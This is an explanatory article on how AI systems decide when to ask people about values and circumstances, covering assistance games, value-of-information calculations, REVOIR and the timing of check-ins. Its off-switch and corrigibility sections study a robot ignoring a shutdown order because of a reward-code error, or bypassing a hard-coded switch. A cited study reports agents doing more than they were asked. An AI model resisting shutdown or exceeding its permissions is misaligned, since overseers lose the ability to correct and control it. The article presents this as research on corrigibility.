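# How AI systems ask people about values and circumstances they cannot observe

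## What an AI system cannot observe, and why it has to ask

An AI system that acts for people needs information that its data do not contain. A language model's training text covers arthritis, staircases and old age, but not whether a particular woman can still get up to her own bedroom, or how much comfort she would give up to stay in her house. Developers can try to fill such gaps by guessing from a person's past behaviour, or they can have the system ask. Consultation is any process in which an AI system, or its developer on its behalf, asks people for information and lets the answers change what the system does. Examples include a phone assistant asking how many guests are coming before it books a table, and a company surveying the public before it rewrites the rules for its model.

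Researchers usually treat the subject as part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and care about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers from that field and found its definitions diverse and often shallow. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Under that definition, a developer cannot collect people's values only once. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made an early case for learning values by asking people questions.

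### Values and circumstances

A hypothetical town uses an AI system to plan home-care visits, including which carer goes to which house, when, and for how long. The system has addresses, diagnoses, staff rotas and a log of past visits. It has no record that one resident, a widow in her eighties, can no longer climb her stairs, or that she would rather risk a fall than give up her independence by having someone in the house every morning. The town also has too few carers this winter, so some residents will have to wait, and nothing in the data shows whom the town would serve first.

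The stairs are a circumstance, a fact about someone's situation that they know and the system cannot observe. Her preference for independence is an individual value. The town's order of priority, if it has one, is a collective value.

A question about someone's circumstances has a true answer. The resident almost certainly knows whether she can climb the stairs, and a visitor could check. The system can still get this wrong, perhaps because nobody asks, because she hides the trouble for fear of being sent to a care home, or because she answered truthfully in March and her knee gave out in June. Each of these is a factual error that a visit or a later question can correct.

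General data cannot replace asking the person. The planner might learn from medical statistics what share of women her age struggle with stairs, which helps in deciding whether to ask but doesn't establish whether she does. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents that operate phones handle this limit. Seven agents received a log of 3,051 past events from one fictional user's phone, and 130 requests that left details out. When the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, an agent can identify the restaurant from the habits recorded in the log, but not the hour or the size of the party, which depend on the occasion. Every agent did worse on the details that only the user could supply. The strongest, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.3% on details it could get from the log and 51.3% on the others, and it asked for only about 44% of what it needed to ask. The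 user was played by a language model that had been given the answers in advance, so the result is good evidence that agents fail to ask but doesn't show how often real people know the answer.

Values are unobservable for a different reason. No visit to the house would show whether the resident prefers independence to safety. She may never have weighed one against the other until someone asked, and then her answer depends partly on how they asked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite survey research in which even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. The resident could sincerely give two different answers a week apart, and there would be no fact to settle the question, as there is with the stairs.

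The collective value may not exist in anyone's head. Residents have opinions about who should wait, but the town has no priority until some procedure combines them. Simple pooling can also lose important differences between groups. In the hospital example in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), nurses may focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, and physicians more on diagnosis and treatment, so an average over both groups would describe neither.

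Irving and Askell point out that values are entangled with many facts about the world, and they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two when building a model. The resident's wish for independence, for example, depends on how likely she thinks she is to fall and how soon she thinks someone would find her. If she is wrong about either, her answer about values contains an error that better information could correct. The distinction is still useful because it helps identify which part of an answer an outsider could check.

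### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish a person's stated preference, which is what they say they want, from their revealed preference, which is what their choices suggest they want. Paul Samuelson developed the idea of revealed preference in the 1940s. If the resident says on the telephone that she would welcome a morning visit, but the log shows that she has cancelled most of her morning visits, her stated preference is for morning visits and her cancellations suggest a revealed preference against them.

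The log can mislead too, even though actions may seem more reliable than words. Li lists several reasons: a person's surroundings may constrain them, they may be trading one value off against another, or they may have adapted their wants to what they can get. All of these could apply to the cancelled visits. The carer may come at seven, before the resident can reach the door. She may want the help but want her privacy more. She may have stopped wanting to use her upstairs rooms only because she can no longer reach them. If so, a planner that follows her revealed preference will help keep her downstairs.

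### Why watching is not enough

Dynamic discrete choice, a field in economics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a field in machine learning, both try to infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes their shared set-up. A person has a reward function, which is a numerical score for how good each action is in each situation, and beliefs about what each action will lead to. The person picks actions that maximise expected reward, and the analyst works backwards from those actions to the reward function. Both fields face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

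A person's choice may not reveal how much of it comes from her beliefs and how much from her goals. Suppose the resident turns down a free stair rail that would prevent any fall, because she finds it ugly and rates that drawback at 2 units. She might put the chance of a fall this year at 1 in 100 and the harm at 100 units, or the chance at 1 in 10 and the harm at only 10 units. Either way, the expected harm is 1 unit, less than the drawback of the rail, so she refuses. In the first case she dreads falling and may be underrating the risk, so the planner should send someone to explain it. In the second she thinks a fall is more likely but does not much mind, and the planner should probably leave her alone. Offering her rails she dislikes less would give a more exact estimate of the product of the two numbers but would never separate them, whereas asking her how likely she thinks a fall is might.

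That example assumes that she reasons well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption, which makes the problem much harder. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p* that turns what the person wants into what they do, including every bias and mistake. Together these produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows π completely, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π regardless of the reward.

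At least three absurd accounts fit the resident's behaviour exactly. She could be perfectly rational and want whatever she does at every moment, she could want nothing and act by reflex, or she could want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour does not help an observer work out the person's goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward. Every pair must contain enough information to reproduce π, and a few extra lines of code turn a description of π into any of the three absurd pairs, so those pairs are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account takes more code because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies, though they argue this informally rather than prove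 it. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and the length nearly unchanged, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

People's wishes can still be inferred from their behaviour, but only with assumptions that come from outside the behaviour. People infer each other's wishes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that humans share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Nobody could derive these beliefs from observation alone. Strictly speaking, the theorem also applies to asking, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour. Asking adds a modest assumption, that people's answers mostly mean what they appear to mean. An observer can test that assumption for circumstances by going to look, but it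 is much harder to test for values.

There is also good evidence that watching works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. In such a case, it may not matter much whether the fitted reward is the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes imitating someone, where the inferred preferences need only help the imitation, from understanding someone's motives, where they have to be right. The home-care planner is closer to the second situation, since it will offer the resident arrangements she has never had the chance to choose or refuse.

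*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. Subjects made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. On 13 new lotteries, the copy with the choices matched the subjects' own picks 74% of the time, against 71% for the copy with the instructions, across 267 people. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When subjects had to pick one of the two methods, they chose the one that suited them better no more often than chance.

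This is evidence against the idea that people can simply write down what they want, but much weaker evidence against asking them questions. The lotteries displayed every prize and probability, so the experiment had no private circumstances for the agent to miss and little room for hidden beliefs. The 13 choices were also answers to questions the experimenters had designed. Ellis and Huang also found that instructions written by an AI in the same setting predicted about as well as the choices did, which suggests the problem was that subjects had difficulty putting their preferences into words.

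### The 2019 proposal

Irving and Askell started from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, though people may still be able to judge particular cases. Developers would therefore ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to do well according to that model. But people do not answer such questions reliably, so the machine learning is not the only source of uncertainty. People have biases, they lack knowledge that some questions require, and some questions demand more thought than they can give. These weaknesses affect the answers differently depending on how the questions are asked.

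Those are uncertainties about people, and Irving and Askell argued that machine-learning researchers lack the training to settle them. They called for social scientists who know how to design experiments, and they proposed experiments that replace the AI with people. Their own informal trials show why. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge, and one expert was told to lie. The judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest expert never noticed. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers for this work.

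### The steps of consultation

Consultation has six steps: notice a gap, decide whether to ask, choose whom and how to ask, interpret and combine the answers, act, and check the result with the people asked.

Gaps are hard to notice because the planner's records have no empty box labelled "stairs". In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) argue that language models lack facts about a person and also have no record of which kinds of fact are missing. They put 30 requests for advice to five models on behalf of ten invented people. When they supplied some personal background, the share of replies with made-up content rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, and all five models mentioned fewer relevant gaps. Some of that drop is expected, since a model doesn't need to ask for a fact it already has. But the background still left many relevant gaps. When Litvak and Liu kept it the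 same and added a list of headings such as health, deadlines, dependants and past attempts, each either filled in or marked unknown, Claude Sonnet 4 went from mentioning 2.18 relevant gaps per reply to 4.24. Usefulness fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The test was small, and another language model did the scoring.

Even when the planner notices that it is missing information, it may do better not to ask. A question takes the resident's time and tries her patience, and if she already sleeps downstairs, the answer may not change any visit. Formal models called assistance games treat the decision whether to ask as a calculation. In these models, a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

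Whom an AI system should ask depends on what it needs to know. A resident can say how she manages her stairs, and perhaps her daughter can too. Who should get care first is a question for the whole town, including people who pay for care but don't receive it. The wording also matters, because people are likely to just say yes to "Are you managing?" but will give a date if asked "When did you last sleep upstairs?"

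The replies then need interpretation. A date in February implies something about the stairs that the resident did not say outright, and several hundred conflicting opinions about who should wait need to be aggregated, or combined into one result. Consultation by definition also includes acting on that result, so a survey that cannot change the rota does not count.

As a final check, the planner shows the resident her new rota, which includes a Sunday with no visitor, and asks whether this is what she meant by independence. The townspeople need the same opportunity, because those who agreed that the frailest should come first may change their minds once they see whose visits that rule postpones.

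## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

The home-care planner's records don't show how the widow wants her mornings arranged. A phone call would probably settle it. Whether the call is worth making depends on what the planner would do after each possible answer, and how much better that would be than acting on what it already knows. Assistance games formalize this comparison.

### Assistance games

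*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the version of the game that later researchers built on. The game has two players, a human and a "robot", which can be any AI system. It begins with a randomly chosen state of the world, *s*, and a randomly chosen parameter, θ, that determines how good every outcome is for the human. Only the human observes θ, but both players know how likely each value of θ was beforehand. At every step the players see the current state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

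Because the human and the robot share a reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it. In one example, a person makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then probably infer that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, because this shows the robot that she values the two almost equally.

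Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players lose nothing if their policies depend only on the current state, θ (for the human) and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ. An answer therefore matters only by changing that belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that, in these games, the size of the change should depend on what the person would have said if θ had been different. "I'm managing, thank you" is very informative if the widow usually complains, but almost uninformative if she says it to everyone.

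Working out the best policies is hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, while its own environment has about 10^400. Serving several people adds another difficulty. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that each person may gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

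### The value of an answer

Write *b* for the planner's current belief and *R*(*a*, θ) for the reward from arrangement *a* if her true wishes are θ. If the planner acts now, it has to pick one arrangement that does best on average:

value of acting now = max over *a* of E[*R*(*a*, θ)], with θ drawn from *b*.

If it asks, it receives some answer *m*, which turns *b* into a new belief *b*ₘ, and it can pick a different arrangement for each answer. Asking costs *c*, which covers her time as well as the staff's:

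value of asking = E over *m* of { max over *a* of E[*R*(*a*, θ)], with θ drawn from *b*ₘ } − *c*.

The planner should ask if and only if asking has a higher value than acting now. The value of information is the difference between these two values before subtracting *c*.

That difference is never negative for a planner that reasons correctly, because it could always ignore the answer. The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Averaged over all the answers she might give, the planner's later beliefs equal its present beliefs, so any single arrangement has the same expected value before and after the call. Choosing the best arrangement for each answer can raise the expected value but never lower it. The proof assumes that asking changes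 only the planner's information. If the morning slot might go to someone else while the planner waits for her to ring back, that loss is part of *c*.

### A worked example

Today the planner must book either one long visit in the morning (option A) or two short visits later in the day (option B). It assigns a 70% probability to her wanting A. A right choice is worth +10 and a wrong one −20, because a bad arrangement may lead her to refuse care altogether.

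Booking A without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Booking B is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. The value of acting now is therefore 1.

If her answer is always correct, the planner always books the right option and gets 10. The answer is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the planner should ask whenever the call costs less than 9.

Now suppose her answer is right 90% of the time, perhaps because she sometimes misunderstands what the options involve. She says A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and when she does, A is right with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. She says B with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and when she does, B is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Either way, the planner does best to follow her answer. It is then right 90% of the time overall, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This is 6 more than it would expect without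 asking, so asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 6.

At 70% accuracy, the answer is worth nothing. She says B with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. She is equally likely to want A or B when she says B, so the planner has no reason to switch. If she says A, the planner books A, as it would have without asking. Either way, it can do no better than booking A, so it gets 1, as before. With two options and these payoffs, an answer has value only if it is more accurate than the planner's own guess. How accurate people's answers are in practice is an empirical question.

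The result changes if the planner can also leave the present rota alone, at a value of 0. If she says "B", the odds are 50–50 and both A and B are worth −5, so the planner should do nothing. Her answer is too unreliable to justify switching to B, but it is still a good reason not to book A. The planner books A only when she says "A", which gives 0.49 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = 3.1, so the same 70% answer is now worth 2.1.

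Judging questions one at a time can also undervalue them. Suppose a hospital bed downstairs is worth +10 if it fits in her front room and she would agree to sleep there, and −20 otherwise, and the planner gives each condition an independent 50% chance. If the planner learns only that the bed fits, the expected value of buying it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the planner still would not buy it. The same is true if the planner learns only that she would agree. Each question alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth 2.5, because both answers are yes a quarter of the time and buying the bed is then worth 10.

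### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many question-asking systems use another standard, expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer will reduce the system's uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy, *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(θ) log₂ *b*(θ), which is 0 bits when the system is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The expected gain from a question is *H*(*b*) minus the average entropy after the answer. These systems typically keep asking until they reach a chosen level of confidence or run out of questions.

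A truthful answer about A or B would gain the planner 0.88 bits. Suppose the planner also gives even odds to the widow drinking tea or coffee with her breakfast. Asking about that would gain a full bit, so a planner that maximises information would ask it first. But the carer makes whichever drink the widow asks for, and the rota is the same either way, so the answer has no value to the planner and the call would still take up the widow's time. A 1% chance that she has a dangerous allergy to latex gloves amounts to only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but the planner should very likely ask about it.

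Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which all costs are zero and the reward for doing the task well is replaced by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's true intent. A system is then rewarded for being certain even when certainty doesn't help anyone. The two measures can still lead to the same questions when nearly everything the system is unsure of affects its decision, and in that case information gain is simpler to compute.

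### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) in September 2026. It applies the rule to requests in ordinary language. One of its test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*, which has several right answers because there was a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and more than one television version.

In this test, REVOIR has a language model write five hypotheses about what the user means, such as "the 1947 film". The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weighted hypotheses are its belief. To estimate the value of acting now, REVOIR drafts a reply, has the model rate it against every hypothesis, takes the weighted average of the ratings, and subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading the reply.

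REVOIR drafts five questions and estimates the value of asking each one. For each question and each hypothesis, it has the language model answer as a user with that intent would. It then updates the belief as though the answer were real, drafts a new reply and rates it. To get the value of asking a question, REVOIR averages the ratings over the hypotheses and subtracts a penalty for reading the question and writing the answer. It asks the user the best question only if that value is higher than the value of replying now. Users set the penalties through word budgets. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget.

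Earlier methods mostly assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant replies. REVOIR also handles users who can correct a reply, so acting can itself provide information. It adds a term to the value of acting: the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of a second attempt, minus the effort of writing the correction. It roughly estimates that chance as 1 minus the largest weight, so the estimate rises with uncertainty.

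In the home-care example, suppose the widow would always notice a wrong booking and ring to change it before the first visit, which lowers the booking's value by 3. Booking A at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1, so a perfect answer beforehand adds only 0.9. If she would ring only half the time, booking A at once is worth 5.05 and a perfect answer adds 4.95. A planner that wrongly assumes she will report mistakes will therefore ask far too little.

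Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two benchmarks. In one, ADAPT, an assistant does cooking tasks in a text simulation with over 230 objects, for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions on this benchmark reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Since answers that carry no penalty cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, that assistant must have chosen poor questions or used the answers poorly. Some of REVOIR's lead may also come from keeping an explicit list of hypotheses, since its results depended heavily on how it updated them.

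CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, gives a cleaner test of the asking rule. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a nearly identical copy that maximises information gain instead. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and no corrections, replying immediately scored 0.495 out of 1. REVOIR's best score was 0.553, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The copy peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and with larger word budgets it asked up to 9 without improving. The two best scores are close, and the main difference is that REVOIR stopped asking when further questions no longer helped. An ordinary agent that sampled 20 responses and followed the majority scored slightly higher than both, at 0.564, but used over three times as much computation as REVOIR.

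When users could correct replies, REVOIR's questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation at the largest word budget, and users made an average of 1.3 corrections. The information-gain copy still asked 8.5 questions. At the smallest budget, REVOIR's questions and corrections together rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

Ordinary reasoning agents mostly asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at any setting above "low", and the extra effort did not reliably improve its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to polish their replies rather than to check whether they had understood the request. This fits the iPrefBench result that phone agents asked for less than half of what they needed.

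An AI system can sometimes handle ambiguity without asking a question, by covering every interpretation in its answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the question-asking methods the researchers tested on it. It listed the actors from all the versions of the film, and the scoring did not penalise length. Listing every answer is reasonable for a film query, but the home-care planner cannot book both A and B.

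The users in both benchmarks were simulated, and on CondAmbigQA a language model also graded the replies. Nine people from the researchers' university later read some of the logged conversations. They agreed with the simulated user about whether a reply was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, and they preferred the reply the grader had scored higher in 41 of 57 comparisons. REVOIR also still performed well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies like "just go with your best guess". These checks make the scores more believable, but they don't show how much real users would mind the questions or whether they would bother to correct mistakes.

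### When a system has reason to defer

The same calculation applies when a system has a plan and could let a person veto it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, which the robot does not know for certain, and switching off is worth 0.

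Suppose the planner wants to move the widow from the present rota to option A, and again puts 70% on a gain of 10 and 30% on a loss of 20. Acting is worth 1 and keeping the present rota is worth 0. If the planner waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good change and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The incentive to wait is therefore 7 − 1 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from her veto that the action was bad, so if its goal is to serve her interests, it has no reason to resist.

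If the robot is certain of *U*, it learns nothing from her decision. It is then indifferent to waiting if she never errs, and prefers not to wait if she might err. For example, a planner that is certain the change is worth 10, and expects her to refuse good changes one time in twenty, values waiting at 9.5, so it acts without waiting for her decision.

Between these extremes, the planner's confidence determines how much human error it will tolerate. The table continues the example, assuming that asking takes no time or effort and that she is as likely to allow a bad change as to block a good one.

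| Planner's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting without asking | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

Real people are less likely to err when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. In their model the human permits the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means noisier judgement. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

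Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how steeply her likelihood of permitting an action rises with the action's value. The term on the right is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The term on the left is its gain from the fact that her decisions depend on the action's value. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The paper's example of a person whom a system should not consult is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, because the car has little uncertainty about where it should go and the child cannot judge its driving.

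Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later papers disputed the game theory behind the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it as a game of incomplete information, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) called that setting artificial and proposed another. The 2025 paper still repeats the basic finding that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer. The original result also assumes that the robot loses nothing by consulting the person. If waiting causes a loss, the planner has to subtract it from the 6, as with any other question.

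### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In the home-care case, she knows about her stairs, but only the planner knows which carers are free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that when each player has private information, the best policy can be to act without asking, even if the players share a goal and the human is perfectly rational.

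In the paper's main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
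| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks whether to run the code, without saying which kind it is. The user should then refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running it is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. When asked, the user still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant avoids a question the user could not answer well and risks only the mild failure worth −1.

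Telling her which code it is would be better than either policy. She could then agree in only the two cases where the code works, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy that always leaves the decision to the human. So "Would you like a morning visit?" is a poor question if the home-care planner has information that the only carer free in the mornings is a stranger to the person being asked, and leaves it out.

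Partial improvements in information or communication do not always lead to more consultation. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Being asked now tells her which kind of code the assistant has, and she can make better use of that because she knows her full version number. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it is allowed one more message. More information or communication never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, so asking fewer questions does not by itself mean that the person is worse off.

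That guarantee holds only if the person considers what the system's choice to ask implies. If she ignores this and judges only by what she can see, giving her more information can make the outcome worse, and a system that maximises the shared payoff could then have a reason to keep her less informed. The model also covers only one decision, ignores the time and effort her feedback takes, and assumes that she and the system share a goal. The assistant that runs the older code without asking is right to do so only if its table of payoffs is correct.

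### When the model of the person is wrong

Every result so far relies on the system's own beliefs to decide whether it needs help. Suppose the planner gives option A a 99% probability when its evidence justifies only 70%, and that calling the widow reduces the payoff by 1. The planner calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking for a perfect answer is worth 9, so it doesn't call. At the correct probability, acting is worth only 1 while asking is still worth 9, so not calling loses 8. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. REVOIR has the same weakness. If the user's real intent is not among its five hypotheses, none of the simulated answers will express it, so a question that would have revealed that intent may appear worthless.

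*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from the orders she gives. With a correct model, the ideal robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can recognise when an order is a mistake. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Similarly, a planner whose model includes the time and length of visits but not who makes them would treat the widow's consistent wish to avoid one carer as noise. In the simulations, adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, because they made the robot more obedient and it still learned the person's preferences eventually.

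Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving such systems too many features rather than too few, and checking the model before relying on it. Their robot obeys the first ten orders. During this period, it fits its model to each order alone and checks whether that model would have led it to follow the order. If the model often fails this test, it is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

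*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that uncertainty about values cannot protect against errors in the program that represents them. In its example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows θ, so she can order the safe alternative when the action would be worth −50. But one time in ten the robot's code has a sign error and it computes 2 + 52θ. The action then appears better than the alternative for both values of θ, so the robot takes it even when she tells it to shut down. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which averages to 2.5 over all cases and is more than she can gain from the other cases together.

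The assistance-game theorems do not cover this robot, because they assume that it reasons from a correct reward function and prior. Milli and colleagues' check would catch some errors in these, but Carey points out that a system remains unresponsive to any errors its checks miss. He argues for relying on something smaller that engineers can verify, such as a hard-coded rule that the robot shuts down when told to. In his example, this rule restores a positive expected payoff of 0.9. The protection fails if the robot can reach its goal by bypassing the switch. A rule that the planner must ring the widow before cancelling a visit would likewise fail if the planner could cut the visit to one minute instead.

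## Timing check-ins: schedules, triggers and limited attention

The widow's answers go out of date. When her knee gives out, her rota is wrong until the planner learns about it. The ask-or-act rule determines whether a question is worth asking now, but a system that works for someone over months also has to decide when to ask again. A check-in is a question or request for confirmation that the system sends the person during this work. The system can check in at fixed intervals or after particular events, or it can rely on the person to speak up.

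### What each design misses

If the planner calls the widow every Monday, whether or not its data shows a change, it can learn of changes that the data doesn't show. It will miss any trouble that starts and ends between two Mondays, and it will learn of lasting changes up to a week late. Most calls will take up her time only to confirm that nothing has changed.

The planner could instead ring only after an event, such as a carer reporting that nobody came to the door, or before a step that is hard to reverse, such as reassigning her regular carer to another resident. That way, it would ask her when her answer is most likely to matter. But the system must be able to detect the event, and if the widow starts sleeping on the sofa without telling anyone, the log would not show it. Software agents present the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners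 grant permissions to AI agents, several participants described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. A prompt that appears only when an agent leaves its workspace would not have caught this.

Relying on the widow to ring takes almost no effort while all is well, and she knows about her stairs before any system does. But she has to notice the change, realise that it matters to the planner and be willing to mention it. In Healio's *Electronic symptom reporting reduces ED visits, improves quality of life* (2025), the oncologist Ethan Basch says cancer patients often stay silent because they are unsure when to call, forget or feel reluctant to raise a symptom during a visit, or think it is normal for someone in their situation.

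This design suits people who can see what the system is doing. *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an engineer who keeps three or four coding sessions running and checks in when he needs to. Even he goes back to reviewing each action when the work touches other teams. The widow cannot watch her rota being planned, so she may not know there is anything to correct.

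### How long to wait between check-ins

A simple rule illustrates how a planner could set a fixed interval. Suppose each check-in costs *c*, the widow's circumstances change λ times a day on average, and each unnoticed change costs *L* a day. If the planner rings every *T* days, the calls cost *c*/*T* a day. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two calls, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average. This gives

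average daily cost ≈ *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2 = 0, gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)).

Suppose each call causes a loss of 4 units, changes come once every 40 days on average, and an unnoticed change causes a loss of 20 units a day. The best interval is then √(8/0.5) = 4 days, and the total loss is 2 units a day, half from calls and half from delay. If each call caused four times the loss, the best interval would only double, to 8 days. The planner can also work with rough estimates. With the original numbers, calling every 2 days or every 8 days causes a loss of 2.5 units a day, so misjudging the rate of change, λ, by a factor of four raises the total loss by only a quarter.

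The rule assumes that λ*T* is small (here it is 0.1), so that two changes rarely happen between consecutive calls. If a rota with two mistakes does no more harm than one with a single mistake, the formula overstates the loss from waiting by about 3%. The overstatement would be much larger if her circumstances changed every few days.

The rule also assumes that every call uncovers any change. If the widow has only a 50% chance of mentioning a change in each call, independent of the other calls, the change goes unnoticed for 1.5*T* days on average instead of 0.5*T*, and the best interval falls from 4 days to 2.3. If she reliably reported three-quarters of changes immediately, without being asked, the planner would have to find only the rest and could call every 8 days, at half the total cost. A fixed schedule therefore works best as a backup to the other two designs.

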